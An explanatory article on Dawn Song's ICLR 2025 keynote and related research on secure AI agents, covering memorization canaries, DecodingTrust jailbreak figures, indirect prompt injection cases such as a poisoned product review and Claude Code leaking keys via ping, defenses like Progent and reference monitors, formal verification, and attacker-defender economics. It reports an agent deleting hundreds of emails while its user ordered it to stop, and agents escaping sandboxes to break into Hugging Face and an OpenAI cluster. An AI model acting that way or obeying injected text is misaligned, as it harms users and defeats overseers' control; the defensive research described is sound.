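# Dawn Song's ICLR 2025 keynote on building safe and secure AI

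## What Song said at ICLR 2025

On 25 April 2025 Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an invited talk in Singapore at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading annual machine learning conference. ICLR's program lists the talk as "Towards Building Safe and Secure AI: Lessons and Open Challenges". Song spoke about the risks of building and deploying AI, the use of AI in cyberattacks, and the evidence on which governments should base AI policy. Her background is in computer security. A speaker profile from the events company Informa lists software and network security among her fields, and according to ICLR's announcement of the keynotes she has won an award as the most cited scholar in computer security.

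Song later gave several talks with a similar title, "Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI." The first was a Berkeley lecture, *Lecture 12*, on 28 April 2025, three days after the keynote. She used it again for a lecture that December and for a 2026 talk with Matt White of the Linux Foundation.

The sources for the keynote itself are ICLR's abstract, the conference video of Song's *Towards Building Safe and Secure AI* (2025), and an attendee's notes. The notes combine the keynote with two other talks from 2025 without marking which parts come from which, so a point that appears only in the notes may come from any of the three talks.

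According to these notes on three of her talks, Song began with three kinds of risk: misuse (scams, misinformation and cyberattacks), malfunction (bias and loss of control), and systemic risk (harms to privacy and copyright, and failures that spread from a single bug). She took these categories from the International AI Safety Report, to which she had contributed. She then argued that attackers follow new technology, distinguished safety from security, and went through the known weaknesses of AI models. Next she discussed the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, where she thought attackers started with an advantage, and then defenses. She favored software with machine-checked proofs of security and, for AI agents, rules outside the model that limit which tools an agent may use. The abstract confirms the parts on risks, mitigation and cyberattacks, and also includes a part missing from the notes,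 her proposal for a "science- and evidence-based AI policy".

### The premise about attackers

Song had already stated the premise about attackers in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a talk of a few minutes in December 2023. She said that attackers "always follow the footsteps of new technology development" and sometimes even lead it (Song, 2023). She gave two reasons why this should matter more for AI than for earlier technologies. Attackers gain more by subverting AI as it controls more systems, and the consequences of misuse get worse as AI becomes more capable. Both reasons appear almost word for word in the notes on her 2025 talks and in notes on the December 2025 lecture (*Lecture 12*).

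This is a generalization about history, and Song offered no cases for it in 2023. It works better as a rule that designers should test a system against somebody who is trying to break it, because average behavior on ordinary inputs reveals little about what such a person can achieve. Cases have since accumulated. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Song co-wrote, lists attackers who got into private code repositories through AI agents and others who used browsing agents to reach people's bank accounts.

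Song's distinction between safety and security follows from the same concern. She uses "AI safety" to mean preventing harm that a system might do to the world outside it, and "AI security" to mean protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. Either can fail without the other. In *Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI*, Song and White describe a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, who had told an AI agent to manage her inbox and to confirm before acting. When the agent ran out of room for the text it was working with, the software compressed that text and lost her instruction to confirm. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails while she sent it commands to stop. This was a safety failure with no attacker involved. Conversely, a thief who copies a company's confidential instructions to its model breaches security but may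 harm only the company.

More often, an attacker breaks a system's security to make it do harm. According to the notes, Song therefore counted the adversarial setting as part of safety. On that view, a model that behaves well only with well-meaning users is not yet safe.

### Secrets in the training data

Much of her evidence about models is out of date because it concerns models several generations old, but the methods have lasted better. The notes on privacy start with a paper she co-wrote. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examined whether a neural network that learns to predict text also stores rare strings from its training data, such as a credit card number, that don't help it with the task.

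Their test works by planting a secret. The experimenter picks a format, say "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in random digits, and adds the sentence to the training data. Such a planted sentence is a canary, after the birds miners took underground. After training, the experimenter computes how probable the model makes the canary and every other sentence of the same format, and sorts them from most to least probable. The canary's place in that list is its rank. If R is the set of all possible fillings and |R| their number, then

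exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

Nine digits allow a billion fillings, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary at the top of the list has rank 1, and log₂ 1 is zero, so its exposure is 29.9, the highest possible. At rank 1,000, the exposure would be about 19.9. A canary the model hadn't memorized at all would land on average in the middle of the list, where the exposure is 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries fillings in order, starting with those the model rates most likely.

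In the experiment, the model ranked the planted number, 281265017, first and gave it roughly fifteen times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. The model had only about 600,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), too few to memorize all five megabytes of its financial news.

Planted secrets might behave differently from real ones, so Carlini and colleagues also used emails that a US regulator had released from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent at least one credit card or social security number. They recovered three of ten such secrets in full: two credit card numbers, with exposures of 52 and 48, and one social security number, with an exposure of 32. The other seven had exposures between 10 and 36. Trying all possible credit card numbers would have taken thousands of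 years on one graphics processor. They instead built up each number digit by digit, always extending the most probable beginning, which reduced the time to hours.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out overtraining, the obvious explanation for the memorization. Memorization appeared after a single pass through the data, well before the models reached their best performance, and three standard remedies for overtraining left the canary extractable. Differential privacy did work. It limits how much any one example can change the model by capping each example's influence and adding random noise during training. It cut the canary's exposure from 31 to about 3 or less, but made predictions somewhat worse and training ten to a hundred times slower.

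According to the notes, Song went on to later papers in which researchers extracted personal information from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, so the problem did not disappear with larger models. The exposure measure is still in use. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to language models that developers have trained further on their own data. According to the latter, exposure detects memorization too slight to show up when a model is simply asked for the secret.

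### Models under attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. For this and several other weaknesses, Song relied on DecodingTrust, a set of tests she also co-authored. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotypes, three forms of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. The work was distinctive in measuring the same models under both ordinary and hostile conditions.

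In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,200 harmless and 1,200 provocative sentence openings. Each model wrote 25 continuations per opening, and an automatic classifier checked them for toxic language. The ordinary condition used the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, while the hostile condition used instructions to ignore OpenAI's content policy and prefer rude and toxic language.

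To test robustness, Wang and colleagues used short language tasks, such as judging whether a review is favorable or whether two questions mean the same thing. They compared accuracy on the original sentences with accuracy on sentences altered to mislead a model without changing their meaning. In one case, GPT-4 changed its answer when "skilled" replaced "experienced" in a sentence. One set of altered sentences, AdvGLUE, came from attacks on older models. For a harder set, AdvGLUE++, they attacked open models, including Alpaca, and tested the resulting sentences on OpenAI's models.

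| Result in DecodingTrust | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation, ordinary instructions | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, hostile instructions | 99% | 100% |
| Provocative openings with at least one toxic continuation, ordinary instructions | 32% | 31% |
| The same, hostile instructions | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy on original sentences | 79.1% | 87.6% |
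| Accuracy on AdvGLUE | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy on AdvGLUE++ (attacks built on Alpaca) | 49.2% | 55.6% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on ordinary inputs but was easier to manipulate. Under hostile instructions, its worst continuations were more toxic, and it agreed with stereotypes more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the pattern, and Song repeated it in her 2023 talk. The robustness figures are also a practical worry, because an attacker can develop an attack on a model that anyone may download and then use it on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

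The jump from 0.3% to 100% occurred when the hostile text was in both the user's message and the system prompt, which holds instructions that normally come from whoever builds a product on the model. The 100% figure therefore shows how little the model resisted someone who controlled the system prompt. It is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user of a finished product, who does not control that prompt, would have succeeded.

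*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy language models, places DecodingTrust among the first holistic evaluations of proprietary models and describes such benchmarks as snapshots in time. Its results don't show how current models perform. Song's broader complaint in 2023, that researchers had many attacks and no effective general defense, is less dated. Kim and colleagues still report in their 2026 survey that attackers who adapt to a filter often get past it.

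### From models to agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and data so that it can take actions as well as write text. A chatbot that breaks its rules produces bad text, while an agent can also send that text to somebody or delete a file. Song describes agents as hybrid systems, her term for software that joins AI models to ordinary programmed components. In *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*, Song contrasts these systems with traditional software, which consists only of programs written by humans. In a typical agent, the model plans the steps and chooses the tools, and conventional code carries out its choices.

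Connecting an AI model to other components opens two routes for attack. Song's cybersecurity paper, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), distinguishes attacks that reach the model through the other components from attacks that reach the other components through the model. Indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or email, can use both routes. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak, and the attacker may never interact with the agent directly.

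Song and White give the example of a shopping site where an attacker posts a product review that also contains instructions for AI agents. Later, a shopper asks an agent to summarize the product's reviews. The agent fetches the page, and the attacker's review enters the model's input along with the honest ones. The model follows the hidden instructions as part of its task, directing the browser to a phishing site and passing on the shopper's data. The agent uses only the access the shopper gave it, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into a server.

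A human reader would know that a review should not give orders. The model has trouble with this because it receives the developer's rules, the shopper's request and the reviews as one long sequence, and computes each next word from the whole sequence. A developer can put markers around the reviews and train the model to disregard orders between them. This makes the model less likely to obey those orders, but disregarding them is still a tendency learned from examples. An attacker can look for wordings the examples did not cover or imitate the markers. Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that natural language serves an agent simultaneously as user input, program logic and the message format between components.

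Song and White compare the situation with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Websites used to put the text visitors typed into a form directly into a database command, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, which guarantees that the database never executes the text, but language models have no such separate channel.

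Even with perfect markers, a problem would remain, because people often want an agent to act on instructions it finds. Someone who asks an agent to handle their email expects it to send a file that a colleague has requested by Friday. Whether such a request is legitimate or an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user would approve of, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the words alone. Kim and colleagues trace many input filter errors to this unclear boundary between harmless and harmful instructions. Loosening a filter so that it stops blocking work the user wants also lets more attacks through.

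The danger now extends beyond demonstrations. Kim and colleagues describe EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious document in a company email made an AI agent send confidential data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. They also find that giving an agent more freedom increases the risk. Access to arbitrary web pages gives attackers more places to plant instructions, and access to sensitive files or powerful tools increases the damage when those instructions work.

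Developers have proposed many safeguards, but there is little evidence on how well they work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 sources, identifies 660 pairs of an attack on agents and a safeguard proposed against it. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard against the attack in 278 pairs, and it showed strong coverage in only 32.

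## Ways to secure an AI agent

A developer can try to secure an agent by training its model to resist manipulation, by limiting the agent's actions from outside the model, regardless of the model's output, or by proving mathematically that the agent's software behaves as specified. Song favored external limits for today's agents and called proof the long-term goal. Developers can combine these methods, so the disagreement is mostly about which one an agent's security should ultimately depend on.

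### Training the model

In another invited talk at the same conference, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, Zico Kolter (2025) focused on the model itself. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, argued that developers must be able to strictly enforce their policies on a model. He acknowledged that attackers had usually gotten around such policies, but saw progress in resistance to jailbreaks and in safety pre-training, which instills safe behavior from the first stage of training.

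The equivalent for agents is to teach the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. SecAlign, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues list under model hardening, trains the model on inputs that contain a planted instruction. Each input comes with two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the planted instruction, and training makes the model more likely to give the first. Developers can also put a filter in front of the model, often a smaller model that looks for suspicious text.

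*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Song's group on a defense outside the model, reports tests of agents on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent handles banking, travel, office work and Slack messages while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. An agent built on GPT-4o with no defense carried out the attacker's task in 39.9% of cases, compared with 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% for a Meta model with SecAlign training. The models differ in more than their training to resist attacks, so the gap is only a rough guide to what such training achieves. Three filters, including DataSentinel, which Song co-wrote, raised many false alarms and missed many attacks.

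Even a 4.8% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, fourteen attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and Gray Swan AI, a security company that Kolter advises. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. Operating systems similarly cannot know whether a program is malicious, so they limit its permissions and check its requests. The paper proposes doing the same for agents. A reference monitor, a small trusted program that the model cannot alter, would check every action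 the model requests against an explicit policy.

This requires a policy without gaps. In one of the paper's eleven real attacks, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read and followed an instruction hidden in a code file. It collected secret keys from the developer's machine and sent them out with `ping`, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but `ping` was on the list of commands it could run without asking.

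All eleven attacks involved information flowing where it should not. The paper therefore recommends information flow control in addition to permissions. An information flow control system labels data by origin or sensitivity, carries the labels along as the data moves, and uses them to restrict where the data can go, for example by blocking anything labeled "secret" from leaving the machine. Language models make this difficult because they mix all their inputs. To be safe, the system must give each output the labels of everything the model has read, and soon nearly every output has every label.

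Some critics doubt that outside limits can contain a very capable model, and an incident at OpenAI supports their view. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate and reach the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The position paper replies that the sandboxes left a route unchecked, since the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That explains this breach, but every successful escape uses some unchecked route, and the practical difficulty is finding all the routes beforehand.

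A designer can reduce that difficulty by giving the agent less freedom in the first place. Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions, each running from rigid to flexible:

- input trust: whether the agent reads no outside data, known sources or anything at all
- access sensitivity: how much private data it can reach
- workflow: whether the developer or the model determines the steps
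- action: whether it can only answer, also look things up, or also change things
- memory: whether it keeps information within or between sessions
- tool: whether it uses a known set of tools or arbitrary ones
- user interface: whether it shows plain text or richer, interactive content

### How Progent works

Progent applies privilege control to tool calls, the requests through which an agent reads a file, sends an email or makes a payment. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted recipients. A rule can also specify whether, after Progent blocks a call, the agent stops, the user decides, or the agent receives an error message and continues.

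Suppose a user asks a payment agent to pay Anna's invoice and send Ben his share of the rent, with no payment above 500 euros. Both accounts are in the user's saved contacts. In simplified notation, the policy might be:

```
allow read_file  when file == "anna_invoice.pdf"
allow send_money when recipient in [anna_account, ben_account]
                      and amount <= 500
```

An attacker has hidden a sentence in the invoice telling the agent to send a 400-euro late fee to a third account. The model follows the instruction and requests the payment. Progent selects the rules for `send_money`, checks any that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The only rule here requires Anna's or Ben's account, so Progent blocks the payment and sends the agent an error message. The agent can then pay Anna and Ben. The check involves no language model, so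 the wording of the attack has no effect on it, and further requests to pay the third account would also fail.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. It works from the user's request and the list of tools, before receiving any outside material. An organization, developer or user can add fixed rules that take priority, and the model's rules cannot permit anything the fixed rules forbid.

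Some tasks also require the policy to change partway through. If the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the tools the agent needs depend on the email's contents. After each tool call, a language model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it reads the returned material and drafts a new policy. An attacker may have written some of that material, so Progent checks the draft before using it.

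Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if P′ allows nothing that P blocks. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true, searches for a call that would violate this. If the policy-writing model adds the attacker's account to the list, the solver finds a payment to that account, and the change needs approval. Removing Ben's account once he has his money passes at once. Between approvals, then, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, and it holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that drafts the updates.

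The guarantee does not cover everything that could go wrong with the payment. If the attacker changes the amount on Anna's invoice from 120 to 480 euros, the payment still satisfies the policy. If the agent had taken Anna's account number from the invoice instead of the contacts, the attacker could have replaced that too, provided the user approved the resulting rule. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permissions the task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not restrict harmful text output and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. It also warns that malicious tool results may loosen the policy during updates. The solver now detects this, but a careless user can still approve the looser policy.

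### What Progent achieved and what it cost

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five types of attack. They have revised the paper since April 2025, and the figures here are from the later version. GPT-4o was the agent's model and also wrote the policies.

| Benchmark and defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defense | 39.9% |
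| AgentDojo, initial policy with no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, updates with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, careful human review of policies | 0% |
| ASB, no defense | 70.3% |
| ASB, policies written by GPT-4o | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by hand | 0% |

The headline result of 1.0% comes from a test in which every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. It is therefore weak evidence of how much the solver's check helps, since the check matters only when a user may refuse an expansion. The result mainly shows that GPT-4o writes good policies. The 0% result with human review assumes a user who never grants unrestricted payments and rejects malicious recipients. Shi and colleagues don't claim that Progent stops attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, so they removed two such AgentDojo attacks. In a separate test, attacks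 written to manipulate the policy updates succeeded only slightly more often.

Agents on GPT-4o completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, while agents on some other models did slightly worse with it. Users had to approve only 6% of policy updates. They could avoid those interruptions by automatically refusing any update that expanded an agent's permissions, but then an agent told to follow the instructions in Alice's email might lack the tools to finish. The policy writer also adds model calls to each task.

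Progent also helped models already trained to resist attacks. It reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for the SecAlign model. This is good evidence for combining the two kinds of defense, at least against the attacks in this benchmark.

### The deleted emails

Limits outside the model can also help when nobody is attacking. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to confirm before acting because it existed only in the text the model was working with. A rule in a separate policy would have survived. Written in Progent, the rule would forbid the email deletion tool and refer each blocked call to the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that a policy should hold whether a prohibited action results from an attack, a model error or a misaligned goal.

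Someone would still have had to write the right rule. If a model wrote the policy from a request to manage the inbox and ask first, it might allow deletion, since managing an inbox involves deleting emails. Limiting the number of emails per call would not have been enough, because Progent checks each call separately and the agent could have called the tool repeatedly. Asking the user about every email could also fail, because a user who faces hundreds of requests may start approving them without looking.

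A better limit for this case would let the agent move emails to the trash but not empty it, so that Yue could undo any mistake. Her commands to stop were more text for the model to process, so she also needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on the model, such as a switch that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks every step. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a paper from Song's group, give a small example from banking software. Slightly simplified, it reads:

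for every account a and ledger L, if a does not exist in L, then balance(a, create(a, L)) = 0.

In words, a new account starts with a balance of zero. A tester would check this on some accounts, while a proof covers all possible accounts and ledgers, including combinations nobody would think to test.

Such proofs used to take so much work that formal verification made sense only for a few critical systems. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, had taken around 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

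Song hopes AI will do much of this work, and her group built a benchmark to measure whether it can. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 problems in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The code is usually about nine lines long. The three tasks are writing code from a description, writing a specification from a description, and proving that given code meets a given specification. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the original test, produced correct code for 61.4% of the problems, correct specifications for 51.0% and valid proofs for 3.6%. Letting a model revise its proofs for up to 64 rounds, using Lean's error messages, raised the figure for proofs to 22.2%.

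In December 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle scored 96.8% on Verina. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, presented this as a proof-generation result, but the score also includes refutations. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and showed that another 23 were false. Counting only proofs, as Verina originally did, gives 84.7%. This is the right figure to compare with o4-mini's 3.6%, although Aristotle is a specialized system and o4-mini had only one attempt.

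The benchmark was solved by October 2026. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) proved or refuted all 189 statements with a general-purpose Anthropic model. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proved all 189, and one configuration did so for about $80 in total. Lean should not accept both a proof and a refutation of the same statement, so the second paper presumably used a corrected version of the statements that Aristotle had refuted.

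Larger programs remain harder. Vero tests whether agents can write and verify whole collections of interdependent code based on real software, with 2,705 specifications across 43 projects. The best agent in the August 2026 paper fully completed 27 projects but proved nothing on the hardest ones. Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder test from programs in the language Rust, where a proof must deal with details such as numbers too large for the computer's fixed-size format. Their system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. These are still remarkable results for work that took experts years, and the objection that proofs take too much effort is now much weaker than when Song spoke.

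### What a proof leaves out

The more serious objection is that a proof covers only the properties in the specification. The banking rule above requires a new account to start at zero but places no requirement on other accounts, so a program that erased all of them whenever it created a new one would satisfy it. A second rule could prevent that, but someone would have to think of it first.

Experts make such mistakes even on small problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to examine CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, whose specifications people wrote by hand. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The 23 statements Aristotle refuted are further evidence of these mistakes. In one, the specification for a program that finds the most frequent numbers in a list was wrong when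 several numbers were equally frequent.

AI can help find these errors. A failed proof may lead to a counterexample, and Vero lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy. These methods catch specifications that contradict themselves or the code. They cannot catch the missing rule about other people's accounts, because the code and the specification agree, even though the bank's customers would object to what both allow.

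Agents make the problem worse because users state their wishes in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of "do not share sensitive data". What counts as sensitive depends on the situation, and a formal policy language has no general way to express it. Social harms such as manipulation or unfair treatment are even harder to specify because people disagree about what the specification should require.

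*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, applies the idea of proof to AI systems in general. It calls for a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a bound on the risk. The guarantee therefore also depends on how accurate the model of the world is. Such a model seems feasible for a payment system with a few well-defined operations, but for an agent that advises people or negotiates with them, it would have to predict human behavior.

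In their 2025 cybersecurity paper, Song and her co-authors wrote that no provable defense existed for hybrid systems. That claim is now too strong for some narrow properties, such as Progent's rule that permissions cannot grow without approval, which comes with a proof. CaMeL, another 2025 design, derives the agent's steps from the user's request alone and runs them through an interpreter that enforces a policy, so text the agent reads later cannot change the steps. The claim still appears to be right for an entire agent, however. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking that a policy captures what the user meant as an open research problem, and without that check a system can correctly enforce the wrong policy.

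## Whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more

Secure construction will take time to reach most software, and attackers can use AI in the meantime. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter, Song and three co-authors predicted that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They thought defenders could gain the advantage later with a coordinated effort.

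An early version of the paper supports the forecast with an economic model. A later version relies on two other arguments, that attackers can reuse defensive tools and that attackers have the easier task, and adds a survey of experts. The experts rated the future balance on a scale from 0 (only attackers benefit from AI) to 100 (only defenders do). The average was 34 for two years ahead, 44 for five years and 50 for ten. Opinions varied widely, and about 29% expected defenders to gain more within two years.

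### Tools that both sides can use

Many defensive tools also work for attackers, and Guo and colleagues call such cases equivalence classes. For example, a company can use AI that finds software flaws to repair its product, and an intruder can use the same AI to find a way into that product. Similarly, an attacker who obtains an AI malware detector can keep altering a malicious program until the detector no longer flags it.

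Attackers will therefore benefit from defensive research, but not necessarily more than defenders will. If both sides have the same tool, the outcome depends on what each can do with it, so the forecast is based mostly on the differences between their situations.

### Why attackers could gain sooner

Mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If a defensive AI blocks legitimate traffic, it interrupts the business, and if it misses one attack, the intruder may get in. An attacker whose AI fails can usually try again, so attackers can use unreliable AI earlier than defenders can. This argument weakens as models become more reliable.

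Defenders are also slow to install fixes. After a developer writes a patch, each organization has to test it, resolve conflicts with its other software and install it. According to the early version of the paper, hospitals took 471 days on average. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Guo and colleagues found plenty of research on using AI to write patches but none on using it to deploy them.

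Attackers also care more about scale than defenders do, and less about reliability. Someone who attacks a million systems can profit even if nearly all the attempts fail, so cheap automation is useful to them even when it makes errors. A hospital needs more reliable tools because it has to protect its systems from every attack.

Guo and colleagues also hypothesize that, because AI searches are partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender finds and fixes 80, and an attacker independently finds 10. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the chance that the defender has fixed all 10 is only about 10%. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both sides will tend to find those, so the defender is more likely to have fixed the flaws the attacker finds.

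### The economics of an attack

The early version's model considers one target of value V. An attack costs C_A, a defense costs C_D, and p is the probability that the attack succeeds. Spending more on the attack raises p, and spending more on the defense lowers it. A successful attacker gains V and the defender loses it, so the expected payoffs are

attacker: pV − C_A

defender: −pV − C_D.

An attack is worthwhile when p > C_A/V. The model assumes that an undefended target is certain to be lost, so defending it is worthwhile when p < 1 − C_D/V. Above that value of p, the defender does better to give up the defense. (The paper prints this last condition with the inequality reversed at one point.)

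In an example with invented figures, a company's database is worth $100,000, its defense costs $20,000, and an attack costs $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker would spend $10,000 for an expected gain of $5,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $2,000, the attacker can expect a $3,000 profit and has reason to attack. The defense is still worth paying for unless the attack's chance of success rises above 80%.

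Now suppose AI also improves the defense, at no extra cost, so that only 1% of attacks succeed. The attacker would have to spend $2,000 for an expected gain of $1,000, so it again decides not to attack. The model alone therefore doesn't show which side AI helps more. To derive their forecast, Guo and colleagues assume that at first an extra dollar spent on attacking raises p by more than an extra dollar spent on defense lowers it. They base this assumption on the equivalence classes and asymmetries, so the model shows what follows from those arguments but adds no independent support.

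Assuming that an undefended target is certain to be lost also overstates the value of defense. If the undefended database had only a 20% chance of being stolen, the company would expect to lose $20,000 without a defense and $25,000 with the original one, including its cost, so it would save money by dropping the defense. A small organization could give up its protection much sooner than the model predicts.

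### The case for defenders

Guo and colleagues give several reasons why the balance could later change. AI developers could give defenders early access to new models. AI could write patches and check them automatically. Developers could also build software that rules out whole classes of attack, and AI has already made the necessary proofs much easier to produce.

A critic of the forecast can argue that defenders need not wait. A software company has its own source code, design documents and tests, while an attacker often has only the finished program. The company can search the code before release, when there are no users to attack, and fixing a flaw then stops every attacker who would have used it. Defenders can therefore win by finding flaws first, even if attackers have equally good tools. Large companies can also afford more computing power than most criminals. One surveyed expert added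 that most attacks exploit easier problems, such as known flaws and wrong settings, which AI could help even small organizations correct.

This argument is strong for new software from a large company. It is weaker for open-source software, whose code attackers can read too, and for old systems that nobody updates. It hardly applies to fraud. Guo and colleagues describe criminals in Hong Kong who stole $25 million by using AI-generated video to impersonate a chief financial officer on a call. A company can train its staff to recognize such tricks but cannot remove the weakness with a patch.

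### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. The twelve launch partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, were to use it on their own software and on open-source software. IBM joined the project in May.

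*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. It counts the flaws published in each firm's products in the six months before and after the launch. If both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in growth measures the effect of access. As a check, it also uses data on 26 large non-Chinese firms up to May 2026, before Anthropic widened access.

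| Outcome for firms with access | Change | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% | Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | up about 150% | Chinese firms |
| Flaws disclosed, up to May 2026 | up about 40% | large non-Chinese firms |
| Share exploited within a month of disclosure | down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Chinese firms |
| Share exploited within three months | down 1.2 percentage points, from 1.9% | large non-Chinese firms |
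| Number exploited within three months | no detectable change | large non-Chinese firms |

The increase in disclosures is convincing evidence that the firms found more flaws. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, and most of the additional flaws disclosed had been found recently. The estimated effect is smaller and less certain when the comparison is with non-Chinese firms, but that estimate covers only the first two months. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 organizations it didn't name. If some of the comparison firms were among them, the true effect was larger than estimated.

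The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two thirds, and Mosk concludes that dilution explains the fall. If a firm discloses 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers still exploit two, the share halves although the number exploited is the same. The firms removed flaws that attackers were not using. Mosk found no sign that publishing these flaws led to more attacks, but he also could not show that the firms prevented any. Some of the removed flaws might have been exploited years later, but six months is too short to tell. Exploitation is also so rare that his data rule out a doubling of the number exploited but not a moderate rise or fall.

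Mosk also did not observe when users installed the patches, the stage where hospitals are slow. The firms fixed flaws reported by one outside program as quickly as before, but flaws they found themselves and have not published may be piling up. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the study implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month.

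The model's effect is also hard to separate from that of increased spending. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, it found a large jump in the ability to develop attacks but could not determine how much better the model was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

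Glasswing therefore supports part of the case that AI helps defenders more, because it shows that large software companies with early access and enough money can find and fix many more flaws. It does not show what happens when attackers have equally good models, since attackers had no access to Mythos during the study. The benefits also went mainly to some of the world's richest firms, though others may have gained indirectly. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' software reported fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products.

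### How quickly AI's abilities have grown

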